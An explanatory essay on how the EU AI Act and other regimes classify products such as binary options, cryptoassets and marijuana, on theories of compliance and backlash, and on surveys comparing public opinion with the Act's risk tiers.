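# When Regulators and the Public Disagree on How to Classify AI

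## Legal categories, moral judgments and the ways they can disagree

Regulatory classification places a product or practice in a legal category, which determines the rules that apply and the authority that enforces them. Governments classify drugs, foods, financial contracts and games of chance this way, and the European Union began classifying artificial intelligence systems with the AI Act of 2024. Officials and legislators rely mostly on legal definitions and estimates of harm. The public often judges the same products on other grounds, such as whether a product looks like a bet or a practice seems to wrong somebody. Sometimes most people would choose a different category from the legal one, or accept the category but want its rules to be harsher or milder.

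### What depends on the category

A binary option is a bet on whether a price, such as a share price or an exchange rate, will go up or down within a set time, often minutes or seconds. A customer who guesses right receives a fixed payment, and otherwise loses the stake. British law historically treated these products as gambling, and the Gambling Commission licensed them, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Product intervention measures for retail binary options*. The law began treating them as investments when Britain wrote MiFID II, an EU directive on financial markets, into national law.

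From 3 January 2018 the firms needed authorisation from a different body, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the FCA's *Consumer warning about the risks of investing in binary options*, the move brought the firms under the rules for investment products and gave customers a right to take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service and, if eligible, access to a compensation scheme. A customer with a complaint about the same kind of bet placed on 2 January still had to go to the firm's own dispute resolution body.

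Binary options came under the FCA's authority because the law had begun to classify them as investments. The FCA then banned their sale to retail customers from 2 April 2019, partly because they worked like bets. Christopher Woolard, one of its executive directors, called them "gambling products dressed up as financial instruments".

Penalties can also depend on the category. Under the AI Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for breaching other duties can reach €15 million or 3%, and fines for giving false information to the authorities can reach €7.5 million or 1%, according to INNOQ's *Article 99*, an annotated edition of the penalty rules.

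The category may also determine which government's law applies. Under preemption, higher-level law displaces lower-level law on the same subject, so a state may lose the power to apply its own licensing rules to a product once that product falls into a federal category. Gasiola (2025), in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, relays a similar worry that if the AI Act sets the maximum requirements that member states may impose, national parliaments cannot add protections against systems the Act leaves unregulated.

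### Definition, estimated risk and intended use

One way to classify something is by definition. Many American states define gambling by three elements: a stake, an outcome that depends on chance, and a prize. A raffle with all three is gambling even if it harms nobody, and a product that lacks one is not, however much money people lose on it. The AI Act also starts with a definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act does not cover software that falls outside this definition.

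Lawmakers can instead classify by estimated risk. The same article defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and to add up the results over every harmful event E:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

P(E) is the probability of the event and s(E) is its severity. If there is a 30% chance of a harm with severity 1,000 and a 70% chance of no harm, the expected risk is 300.

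Calculating risk is simple, but choosing the inputs is difficult, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. Much depends on what counts as the event. Suppose a chatbot harms one user in every million conversations. The risk of any single conversation is tiny, but a service that holds ten million conversations a year is almost certain to cause at least one harm and should expect about ten. Missing data also affect the result. An analyst who estimates probability only from past frequency will put it at zero for a harm that nobody has recorded, so a company that collects little data can report little risk. Gasiola and colleagues call such choices "risk hacking". According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has yet specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

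The third method is based on intended use. Under the AI Act, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that the same provision allows it for medical or security purposes, where the system counts as high-risk. The software could be identical in both cases. The Act takes the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a company's description of its product carries legal weight.

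### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses all three methods in sequence. A system must first meet the definition. The Act then sorts systems into risk tiers, mainly through lists of uses that legislators judged in advance to be dangerous. The examples below come from the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

| Tier | Example | What the law requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour | A ban, in force since February 2025 |
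| High-risk | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other requirements before sale, from 2 December 2027 |
| Minimal risk, with transparency duties | A chatbot | The user must learn that the other party is a machine |
| Minimal risk, without such duties | A spam filter | No specific requirements |

The Commission draws this scheme as a pyramid with four levels and gives chatbots their own level. Gasiola disagrees, arguing that the transparency duties apply alongside the levels rather than forming one. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator (the Bundesnetzagentur), supports this view, since a high-risk system that contains a chatbot must meet both the high-risk and the transparency rules. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, fall outside the pyramid and are subject to separate obligations, which are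 stricter for models trained with computing power above a set threshold.

Several parties decide how AI is classified. Only new legislation can add a practice to the prohibited list, whereas the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list after a risk assessment. Companies also have a say through self-assessment, in which they make the first decision about which legal category their product falls in. A firm whose product appears on the high-risk list may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so remove it from that tier. Gasiola sees a case for this, since legislators who judge a whole class of systems in advance will misjudge some of them. But self-assessment also makes it harder for the regulator to see what is going on.

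### Moral judgments and risk estimates

A risk estimate is a claim about what will probably happen, so better evidence can change it, whereas a moral judgment is a claim that something is right or wrong and need not depend on any probability. For example, some employers might use software to read workers' emotions from their faces. Someone who fears that the software will misread people has a reason to worry less if its error rate falls by half. Someone who thinks employers should not read workers' faces at all has no such reason, and might even object more to software that works well. Many people will hold both views, which makes the two objections hard to tell apart in a survey.

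Regulators, like the public, make moral judgments, and the AI Act contains some alongside its estimates of risk. Gasiola and colleagues read its ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places, which has some exceptions, as resting only on the severity of the intrusion. In their view, an intrusion on the recognised core of a fundamental right outweighs any purpose the system serves. If the Act used expected risk alone, a grave but very improbable violation could be rated as minor.

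Moral and technical judgments can conflict over how to classify an activity, even when both sides agree on many of its risks. In 2023 the Treasury Committee of the British Parliament argued that retail trading in unbacked cryptoassets, such as Bitcoin, resembles gambling and that the law should treat it that way. According to SCL's *Treasury Committee publishes UK government's response to Regulating Crypto report*, the committee feared a "halo" effect, in which people would take the label of a financial service as a sign that the activity was safe. HM Treasury, in *Regulating Crypto* (2023), acknowledged many of the same risks to consumers but firmly rejected the proposal because the proposal conflicted with the recommendations of international standard-setting bodies. This dispute was between politicians and a ministry, so it is weak evidence of what most Britons thought.

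Calling something gambling is also different from calling it wrong. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in 25 countries about the morality of gambling. In Indonesia 89% called it morally wrong, as did 71% in Italy. In Australia 25% called it acceptable and 43% did not regard it as a moral issue. Only 29% of Americans called it wrong, according to a Deseret News (2026) report on the same survey. An American who insists that some financial product is "really" gambling may therefore want it licensed and age-restricted but not banned.

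In other disputes, both sides agree on what the thing is but differ over how strictly the law should treat it. For example, few people doubt that marijuana is a drug, but people disagree about whether it belongs among the most tightly controlled ones.

### Permissive and strict mismatch

A classification more lenient than most of the public would choose can be called a permissive mismatch. American prediction markets are probably an example, because the federal derivatives regulator treats contracts on sports results as financial products, while most Americans see them as gambling.

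A strict mismatch is a classification harsher than most of the public would choose. American federal law, for example, has long kept marijuana in Schedule I, its most restrictive class of drugs. Yet 64% of adults in a 2025 Gallup poll said its use should be legal, according to *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (Cerda and Gramlich, 2026). In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana sold under a state medical licence to the less restrictive Schedule III and left the rest in Schedule I.

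### Compliance, enforcement and backlash

A mismatch between legal categories and moral judgments can show up in several places, including whether firms and users obey the rules and whether officials enforce them. Marijuana has produced signs in all of them. According to Cerda and Gramlich, 23% of American adults said in 2024 that they had used marijuana in the past year, most of them presumably in breach of federal law. Nearly 15,000 marijuana dispensaries were open across the country that year, and 79% of Americans had one in their county. Shops cannot trade so openly unless federal officials largely leave them alone.

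Backlash is organised political or legal action to reverse, override or get around a classification. Colorado and Washington became the first states to legalise recreational cannabis use in 2012. By May 2026, twenty-four states and the District of Columbia allowed it, though these laws did not change the drug's federal classification.

These outcomes need separate evidence because any of them can occur without the others. A company may fully comply with a rule while paying lobbyists to repeal it, and a person who quietly but regularly breaks a law may never sign a petition against it. In a permissive mismatch, firms may have almost nothing to disobey because the rules require so little. Public discontent would then appear in legislatures, in courts or among customers who stay away, and a regulator who looked only at compliance figures would miss it.

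Two beliefs affect which of these outcomes follows. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and be obeyed, and it rests largely on fair procedure. Moral credibility is the belief that the content of the law matches the community's sense of right and wrong. An American can think that Congress had the right to prohibit marijuana but that the prohibition is wrong. Another can welcome the 2026 change but resent how the government made it. The distinction also appears in the argument over AI, where the legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, whose criticism *Bounding the Black Box* cites, object that the AI Act equates an acceptable level of risk with trustworthiness, when trustworthiness also requires legitimate institutions.

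### Regulators with interests, majorities with doubts

Regulators are not always neutral experts. The Justice Department moved medical marijuana following an executive order from President Trump, and Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the department was "delivering on President Trump's promise". Blanche used a power to reschedule drugs under an international treaty, while the wider question of marijuana went to a hearing. In *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*, Angell (2026) reported in November that the Drug Enforcement Administration had filed its final brief and the hearing was still awaiting a decision. Either classification may be defensible on medical grounds, but the timing was political. Britain also reclassified binary options because of a European directive, without any new finding about their dangers.

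Poll majorities need the same scrutiny. Gallup offered two answers on marijuana, legal or not, and 64% chose legal. When the Pew Research Center offered three answers in January 2026, 55% wanted marijuana legal for medical and recreational use, 33% for medical use only, and 11% not at all. Support for legal marijuana is therefore 55%, 64% or 88%, depending on the question and what counts as legal.

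People may also lack a firm opinion about a law. In the same Pew survey, Cerda and Gramlich found that 21% thought their own state's marijuana laws were too strict, 19% not strict enough and 36% about right, while 24% were not sure. Even in states that prohibit the drug or allow only products low in its main psychoactive compound, 40% called the law too strict and 27% did not know.

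## What theories of law and social norms predict

A legal category has little effect unless somebody enforces it, as the open trade in marijuana shows, and officials depend on other people for much of the enforcement. Economists have asked when those people will help, while psychologists and legal scholars have asked what makes people feel they ought to obey. Their answers depend on whether most people find a classification too harsh or too lenient.

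### Laws that depend on reporting

In 1626 Louis XIII outlawed duelling in France, and the crown executed some officers who took part. French officers nevertheless fought about 10,000 duels in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) attribute this largely to duels going unreported. The authorities saw few duels, and the witnesses and participants belonged to a class that regarded duelling as normal.

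Much modern enforcement also relies on tips. In the published 2017 version of their paper, Acemoglu and Jackson cite a 2014 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips accounted for 42.2% of initial fraud detection and law enforcement agencies for 2.2%.

Their model is a game between people or firms. Each player chooses, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far to go in some behaviour that harms others, such as hiding sales from the tax authority. Each has a preferred level but also wants to match the level of a partner, who is randomly assigned after the choice, because it is awkward to hide half of a transaction when the other side wants to hide only a quarter.

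The law is a cap, L, on the behaviour. Officials detect a violation with a fixed probability. If they miss it, the partner can report it, but only if the partner obeys the law, since an investigation would expose a partner who does not. A violator who gets caught pays a fine and must come down to the cap. The payoff to player i in the 2017 version is:

uᵢ = −a(Bᵢ − θᵢ)² − (1 − a)(Bᵢ − Bₘ)² − ζₘBₘ − ζₒΣBⱼ − [η + (1 − η)wₘ] × I × φ

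- **Own preference:** Bᵢ is what player i ends up doing and θᵢ is what i would prefer. The weight a lies between 0 and 1.
- **Mismatch:** Bₘ is the partner's behaviour. The smaller a is, the more players care about matching.
- **Harm from others:** ζₘ measures the harm that i suffers from the partner's behaviour, and ζₒ the harm from that of everyone else.
- **Expected fine:** φ is the fine and η the probability of official detection. The term wₘ is 1 if the partner reports and 0 if not, and I is 1 if player i chose to exceed the cap and 0 if not.

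In the basic model, a law-abiding partner always gains by reporting a violator, because the report lowers the violator's behaviour, which reduces both the mismatch and the harm. The risk of breaking the law therefore depends on how many other players obey it.

As a simplified illustration with numbers that do not come from the paper, suppose the fine is 100, officials detect 10% of violations and every law-abiding partner reports violations. If 90% of partners comply, a violator's chance of getting caught is 10% + 90% × 90% = 91%, and the expected fine is 91. If only 30% comply, the chance is 10% + 90% × 30% = 37%, and the expected fine is 37, even though the law, the fine and the number of inspectors are the same.

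Violators keep the gain from breaking the law unless they are caught. Leaving mismatch aside, breaking the law is profitable if the gain is more than about 59 where 30% comply, or more than about 1,000 where 90% comply. Officials would have to catch 87% of violations themselves to raise the expected fine from 37 to 91 without more help from partners.

Because of this feedback, one law can have several stable outcomes. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that if the fine is high enough, everyone obeys. Below that level, everyone may still obey, but there are also equilibria in which some players break the law because they expect others to. They cite tax evasion, which the International Monetary Fund put at 30% in Greece and 7% in Britain in 2011. The comparison fits the model but does not prove it, since the countries also differ in many other ways, including the size of their shadow economies.

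### Strict laws and sudden changes

When lawmakers lower the legal limit, the law becomes harder to obey, and some players who used to comply break it. Those players can no longer report anyone, so others can break the law with less risk. A law that forbids what most people do can therefore increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce.

A higher fine leads fewer players to break the law, but those who still do go further. Violators can do as they like only when they meet one another, and those who remain after the fine rises have more extreme preferences.

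A stricter cap has the opposite effect if a partner's behaviour does enough harm, because players then obey so that they can still report it. This exception could matter for AI. A worker whose employer uses banned software to read emotions is harmed directly and has a strong reason to report it, if the worker knows about it. Two companies that both benefit from exchanging a banned tool have no such reason. Acemoglu and Jackson also show that violations increase when violators can easily find each other, as smugglers can.

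Adding generations to the model shows how behaviour changes over time. Each generation chooses its behaviour once, when young, and deals with members of the generation before it. If lawmakers suddenly impose a cap far below current behaviour but exempt older players who obeyed the previous law, the older players could report the young but don't, because a report would force their younger partners to behave very differently from them. Young players foresee this and all break the law. Some members of later generations obey, but law-breaking persists.

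If lawmakers lower the cap in small steps, each generation loses little by obeying, and its behaviour becomes the norm for the next. Society can then reach the same strict cap with everyone complying. In another hypothetical example, everyone behaves at 0.5, cares almost only about matching others, and expects official enforcement to reduce a violator's payoff by 0.01. If the cap suddenly drops to 0.1, a young player who obeys ends up 0.4 away from an older partner and loses 0.4² = 0.16, so the player breaks the law. If the cap drops only to 0.45, a player who obeys loses just 0.05² = 0.0025, so the player obeys. Eight such steps bring the cap to 0.1.

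The proof assumes that officials detect few violations and that people care much more about matching their partners than about their own preferences. In a summary for the policy site VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson give smoking as an example of gradual restriction. Governments banned it first in restaurants, cinemas and bars, then in offices, and social norms changed as the bans spread. Medical evidence was also changing attitudes, so it is hard to tell how much the gradual approach contributed.

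A strict law can also weaken other laws, because people who break it risk exposure if they report a breach of another. Acemoglu and Jackson find that adding a very strict second law increases violations of the first, but adding one of similar strictness reduces them. They suggest that harsh laws on minor drug offences in American inner cities turn many residents into offenders, who then cannot help the police against gangs.

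A norm in this model is what people do, which may differ from what they think is right. Even if most people in a poll call a rule too strict, few may break it, because most of them may not want to do what it forbids. For a rule on AI companies, the behaviour of developers, their staff and their business customers would matter more than general opinion. The players cannot vote, sue or lobby for a different law, so the model cannot predict backlash.

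It also covers only strict mismatch, because players want to break a cap only if it lies below what they would otherwise do. In a permissive mismatch, someone who dislikes what companies do usually has no violation to report.

### When outsiders want to stop a lawful trade

The economist Alvin Roth studies transactions that a buyer and a seller both want and that other people want to prevent. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) begins with a 1998 referendum in which Californians voted 60% to 40% to ban the sale of horsemeat for people to eat. Many Californians did not want anybody to eat horses. The measure did not concern food safety, and owners could still kill horses for other purposes. Roth's list of markets that have met with similar objections includes gambling, prediction markets and lending at interest.

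Roth's cases suggest several ways objectors can act, though he offers no theory of how they do. They can refuse to buy, but this achieves little if they were never customers. Californians who did not eat horse meat, for example, could not stop the trade by refusing to buy it. Refusal should work better against a chatbot that depends on millions of uneasy users than against software that sorts job applications, because the applicants who may object to that software do not buy it.

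Local bans are another channel. Some French towns banned dwarf tossing, in which customers pay to throw a person with dwarfism. A performer who made his living from it sued and at first won. In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the bans on the ground of human dignity, and a United Nations committee later sided with France. Lawsuits can therefore come from people who profit from a trade as well as from its opponents. Where a higher level of government can override local law, these lawsuits may depend on which government has the right to decide, as they have when American states resisted sports contracts.

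Objectors can also go to national politicians. In July 2003 the American government dropped a plan to fund a prediction market on terrorism after senators attacked it. Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, said he could not believe that anyone would propose "that we trade in death". Other prediction markets continued to thrive, so the subject of the bets seems to have mattered more than the type of contract.

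Roth thinks it is hard to predict which trades people will find repugnant. Many places ban dwarf tossing, yet wife carrying, in which men race while carrying women, has a world championship. Companies may also encourage repugnance when it benefits them, which Roth suggests may explain why life insurers oppose investors who buy policies from dying people. A poll showing widespread dislike is therefore a poor guide to whether organised opposition will follow, and it may help to ask who would fund that opposition.

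Sometimes changing a product is enough to overcome objections to it. American law forbids the sale of kidneys, but exchanges between patient-donor pairs have met with little opposition. Life insurance also struck people as repugnant in the early 1800s because it resembled a bet on somebody's death. Laws on "insurable interest" partly addressed this by limiting who could benefit from a policy. They left life insurance legal but prohibited the form most like gambling, a policy held by someone with no interest in the insured life, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called "a pure wager" in 1911.

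### Law as a signal

A classification may also change public opinion, and so reduce or widen the mismatch. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, model people who decide whether to do something that costs them effort or money but benefits others. Other people draw conclusions about their character from the choice. The gain in reputation from doing the right thing is:

Δ(v*) = μ[E(v | v ≥ v*) − E(v | v < v*)]

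Here v is a person's concern for others, and people whose concern is at least v* do the right thing. E is the average concern in each group, and μ is how much people care about their image. The first average measures the honour of doing the right thing, and the second measures the stigma of not doing it. The stigma is severe when almost everyone does the right thing, because only the least considerate people don't, and weak when almost nobody does, because failing to do so then reveals little about a person.

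Lawmakers may know more than the public about how harmful an activity is or how many people already behave well, so the public can draw conclusions from the laws that lawmakers pass. A tough law may convince people that the harm is serious, which gives them another reason to comply. But people can also infer from a heavy penalty that many others misbehave, which weakens the norm. Bénabou and Tirole find that a milder law works better in that case, because it implies that most people do the right thing without much pressure.

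Bénabou and Tirole's argument extends to legal categories, though they do not discuss these as such. If regulators call an AI system "high-risk", buyers may come to distrust it, and employers who use it may face more criticism. If regulators call a bet a financial contract, the bet may lose some of the stigma of gambling, much as British MPs feared a "halo" around cryptoassets. Public opinion could then move towards the law. This should happen less when people suspect that lobbying decided the classification, because they then learn little about harm from it.

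Research by Galbiati and colleagues on Britain's Covid lockdown, which Bénabou and Tirole cite, gives the general idea some support. After the government introduced the rules, many more people believed that most others approved of social distancing, and this change was associated with less travel. But an emergency in which the government clearly had special information is a favourable case for the theory, and a technical ruling on software might have much less effect.

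Bénabou and Tirole also draw on work by Besley, Jensen and Persson on Britain's poll tax, an unpopular local tax that replaced one on property between 1990 and 1993. Evasion rose from about 3% under the old tax to about 15% under the poll tax. It stayed above its earlier level until at least 2009, even though the government had returned to taxing property, and it remained higher in the areas where it had risen most. An unpopular law may thus continue to reduce compliance after its repeal.

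### Fair procedure and unpopular results

People may also obey the law because they think they should. The psychologist Tom Tyler attributes this to legitimacy, and the legal scholar Paul Robinson attributes it to moral credibility. Bowers and Robinson (2012) compare the two accounts in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*. In Tyler's account, people defer to authorities that are neutral, consistent and honest and that listen to them. They can accept decisions they dislike, so a reputation for fairness can support many laws at once.

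In Robinson's account, people defer to criminal law when its judgments match their own view of what deserves blame. Convictions then carry a stigma, witnesses come forward and jurors follow their instructions. People may also accept the law's guidance about unfamiliar conduct when they have no settled view. This moral credibility could be especially useful to a regulator of new AI products, although a regulator with a record of unpopular decisions would not have it.

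The evidence for both accounts has weaknesses, as Bowers and Robinson acknowledge. In his best-known study, Tyler asked people about their view of the justice system and their own petty offences, but people who obey the law may simply be more inclined to consider the system fair. Tyler questioned the same people twice, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The evidence for Robinson's account includes a 1980 survey by Herbert Jacob of 176 adults in Evanston, Illinois. Of those who agreed with the marijuana law, 85% did not smoke the drug, compared with 36% of those who thought it wrong. But smokers have a reason to call the law wrong. Experimenters have tested moral credibility more directly by showing people unjust laws and verdicts.

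The two accounts lead to different predictions when a fair procedure has an unpopular result. Suppose an agency publishes a proposal, hears objections, explains its reasons and then decides that something most people call a bet is a financial contract. On Tyler's account, most objectors will accept the agency's right to decide and keep cooperating with it. On Robinson's, they will still think the classification wrong, and a series of such decisions will make them less willing to help the agency with anything else. If a minister instead imposes a popular classification without consulting anyone, Tyler would expect cooperation to suffer and Robinson would expect little harm.

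Bowers and Robinson conclude that a justice system should seek both legitimacy and moral credibility, but put moral credibility first in the rare cases where it can pursue only one. Robinson developed the moral credibility account, so this conclusion is not entirely independent. Bowers and Robinson also warn that people can mistake the appearance of fairness for actual fairness. A hearing may increase an agency's legitimacy even if nothing said there could have changed the decision.

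Both accounts were developed for criminal justice, where most people know roughly what the law forbids. Bowers and Robinson point out that neither legitimacy nor moral credibility can affect behaviour if the public is unaware of the rule. Few people know how the law classifies the software they use, so either effect may appear only after a scandal or campaign publicises the classification.

### Testable predictions

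For a strict mismatch, the theories imply the following:

- A company's compliance should depend more on whether its business partners comply than on national opinion. Frequent reports from an industry in which most companies break the rule would count against Acemoglu and Jackson.
- A sudden ban should lead to more lasting violations than a gradual one that ends at the same level of strictness, especially if officials detect little by themselves.
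- Reports should remain common if the violation harms the people who can see it, such as workers whom an employer monitors illegally.
- People who break the rule should become less willing to help the same regulator with other rules. If the poll tax is a guide, some of the damage should outlast repeal.

For a permissive mismatch, a different set of results should follow:

- Companies should comply at high rates even while opposition grows. The opposition should appear in local bans, lawsuits and proposed laws, and boycotts should matter mainly where the objectors are also customers.
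- Opposition should concentrate on particular versions of a product, such as bets on deaths. Removing those versions should reduce it more than general consumer protections do, if the objection is to the transaction itself.
- If the law works as a signal, disapproval should fall in the years after the classification, and fall less among people who distrust the regulator's motives. Stable or rising disapproval would suggest that the signal is weak or that people reject it.
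- If Tyler is right, open hearings should reduce the backlash against an unpopular classification. If Robinson is right, they should make little difference as long as the result stays the same.

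## Surveys that compare public views of AI with the law's categories

Predictions about a mismatch matter only where the law and most people disagree. General polls, such as those on whether AI is moving too fast, cannot establish such disagreement because they do not cover particular systems. The AI Act allows a closer comparison because it assigns named uses of software to tiers. Researchers can describe the same uses to members of the public and ask how the law should treat them.

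### Forty-eight systems and three answers

Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, made the most direct comparison. They listed 158 possible uses of AI, which the lawyers on the team classified under the Act, following Gasiola's earlier work on the Act's risk pyramid. They dropped uses that did not clearly belong to one tier and kept 48, of which 12 were minimal-risk, 26 high-risk and 10 prohibited. Some almost identical systems fall into different tiers. Software that infers emotions is high-risk in a shopping mall and prohibited in a classroom. Software that estimates whether somebody will commit a crime is high-risk if it relies on criminal records and prohibited if it relies on personality.

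The analysis covers 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States, whom a survey company recruited through online panels. Each person read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk", answered two comprehension questions about them, and then saw four systems chosen at random, each described in one sentence, such as "an AI system intended to be used to summarize books". Respondents rated how much risk the system posed to thirteen rights and values, such as health, equality and democracy, on a scale from 0 (no risk at all) to 6 (extreme risk). They then said whether it should be banned, regulated in some way or not regulated. The researchers treated these answers as equivalent to the prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk tiers.

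The researchers expected that if people judged risk as the Act does, they would score prohibited systems around 6, high-risk ones 3 to 5 and the rest 0 to 2. Averaged across all systems, scores ranged from 2.57 for risk to the environment to 3.76 for risk to personal data, and the tiers hardly differed. The widest gap between prohibited and minimal-risk systems was 0.67 points, for risk to liberty. People rated prohibited systems reliably worse than high-risk ones on only three of the thirteen counts: liberty, democracy and freedom of expression.

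Their views on regulation differed almost as little. The shares below come from Lima and colleagues' regression on the answers and may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Tier under the Act | Ban | Regulate in some way | Do not regulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal risk (12 systems) | 9% | 81% | 11% |
| High-risk (26 systems) | 14% | 80% | 6% |
| Prohibited (10 systems) | 18% | 77% | 5% |

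Most respondents agreed with the Act only about the high-risk tier. Nearly nine in ten wanted rules or a ban for systems that the Act leaves almost alone, such as film recommendations, which is a permissive mismatch. More than eight in ten did not want to ban the systems that it prohibits, such as those that read students' emotions, which is a strict mismatch. Only about one in four wanted to ban even the prohibited systems that people most disliked. These included one that alters a person's face in a political advertisement and one that guesses people's political views from their appearance and behaviour to target such advertisements.

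Most people have no occasion to break the rules that are stricter than public opinion, because few people run schools or sell emotion-reading software. Millions of people, however, use the products that the law treats more leniently than the public would.

Lima and colleagues also asked people to rate the importance of ten of the Act's requirements, including risk management, human oversight and telling users that they are dealing with a machine. Average scores ranged from 4.05 to 4.58 out of 6, and again the tier made little difference. The researchers suggest that people may prefer a law with minimum standards for every system. The EU's data protection law already works roughly like this, since it covers all processing of personal data but has stricter requirements where the risk is greater.

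### Citizens and businesses in 2020

An earlier consultation had a similar result. From February to June 2020, the European Commission invited comments on its plans for AI, including a proposal, which the Act later adopted, to limit mandatory rules to high-risk systems. Lima and colleagues report that 55% of business and industry respondents agreed with this limit, compared with 39% of citizens.

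The 406 citizens chose to answer a consultation on a policy paper, so they were probably more interested in AI than most Europeans. The other 61% may not all have wanted broader rules. But the wording may have inflated agreement, because the Commission asked people whether they agreed with its approach and presented no alternative. When it sought comments on a more concrete plan that summer, only seven citizens responded.

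### Does "regulate in some way" mean disagreement?

The main difficulty with the 2026 results is the middle answer, "regulated in some way." A respondent who knew nothing about AI could have matched the Act on 26 of the 48 systems, or 54%, by choosing it every time. The shares in the table imply that real respondents matched the Act slightly less often, about 50% of the time.

The survey had no "don't know" option, and people who are unsure often choose a compromise. It also did not ask respondents to weigh the downsides of regulation, such as higher prices or fewer products. EU law does consider such downsides, because it allows limits on the freedom to do business only where they are necessary. Respondents who had to weigh them might have been more willing to leave book summaries unregulated.

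The phrase "regulated in some way" also covers rules that already exist. Three of the twelve minimal-risk systems are chatbots, which already have transparency duties, and a music service that infers its users' tastes must follow data protection law. Somebody who wants these products regulated may therefore agree with the current law. At the other end of the risk scale, Lima and colleagues point out that people who support regulation do not necessarily oppose bans, because a rule that allows a system only under certain conditions prohibits it when they are not met.

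A separate problem is that the descriptions leave out harm. The Act prohibits some practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, but the researchers didn't mention this because it might have pushed people towards a ban. Respondents therefore judged software that infers "a person's income level to show targeted political advertisement" without being told about the exploitation and harm that the prohibition requires. Someone who declined to ban this software might agree entirely with the actual prohibition. The descriptions were also short and left people to imagine the details, so two respondents may have pictured quite different products.

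Online panels also add some uncertainty. The panel company set quotas for age and gender, but 32% of the Spanish respondents reported training or work experience in computing or a related field, which is surely far more than in Spain as a whole. Each system also received only about 118 ratings, so the margin of error on an estimate of 25% is roughly eight percentage points.

The answers are still meaningful. Respondents gave personal data a risk score more than a point higher than the environment, so they were not simply choosing the middle of every scale. Averaged across the tiers, support for bans was 11 points higher in the United States than in Spain, a larger gap than the 9 points between the Act's strictest and most lenient tiers. But the link between people's answers and the particular lines the Act draws seems weak.

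### Live cameras, recorded video and a dispute over rent

Two German surveys tested such distinctions more closely. The first was about remote biometric identification, in which police identify people by their faces or other bodily features, usually on video. The Act's ban on police use in public places applies only to live identification, and the Act classifies the analysis of recorded video as high-risk.

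*Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (Kieslich and Lünich, 2024) reports an experiment with 983 German citizens, run in the summer of 2023, before the Act was final. Each participant read about one of four scenarios, in which the police analysed video either live or afterwards, and either to prosecute criminals or to protect a public event. Participants then rated their support for a ban, for independent audits and for a public register of such systems. Neither timing nor purpose significantly affected support for any of the three measures. On a five-point scale, support for a ban differed by 0.01 between live and recorded video, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a difference much above 0.2.

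Participants' beliefs about the police and the technology mattered more. Support for a ban was higher among those who expected the systems to discriminate and lower among those who trusted AI or law enforcement. Kieslich and Lünich could not tell whether participants had overlooked the difference between live and recorded video or had considered both equally dangerous. Each participant saw only one version and so had no reason to compare live with recorded video. The participants were volunteers from an academic panel and did not represent the German population.

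A later survey gave people much more information. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans to read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both consult an AI system about their rights. When they fail to agree, another AI system handles the case in court without a human judge. Only the court use falls in the Act's high-risk tier. Asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, people gave the advice an average of 3.29 out of 5 and the court mediation 3.28.

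These respondents had a full story and rated both uses, so short descriptions and the lack of a comparison cannot explain the result. The lack of a human element was their second most common worry about mediation but their third about legal advice, behind errors and gaps in the system's knowledge. Even so, their overall verdicts on the two uses were similar. The story covered only one fairly minor kind of dispute, however, and a criminal trial might have produced a wider gap.

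### Moral qualities beyond risk

People do distinguish sharply between uses of AI when researchers ask how acceptable each one is. For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 12 items from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average scores ran from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

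The list included many uses that resemble those in the Act's high-risk tier, and Americans disapproved of some far more than others. Letting AI set criminal sentences without human review scored 1.85, deciding asylum and immigration cases 2.42, hiring without human review 2.73, and monitoring employees' productivity 4.56, where lower scores mean stronger disapproval. Americans also strongly disapproved of a romantic relationship with an AI robot, which scored 1.89, although the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses do not mention romance.

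The list contained extreme cases, and phrases such as "without human review" drew attention to reasons for worry, which probably widened the range of answers. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the public sees all AI as much the same.

To find out why some uses scored so much lower than others, Eriksson and colleagues had each person tick any of five descriptions that applied before rating acceptability: the use was risky, created a benefit for someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability. They then predicted each use's average acceptability from the shares of people who had ticked each description. When they left out one use at a time and predicted its score from the other 99, the five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation between uses, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

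For the 40 uses by organisations, apart from those concerning how people treat AI itself, the fitted equation is:

Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64R + 1.05B − 2.27D − 2.62U − 0.99A

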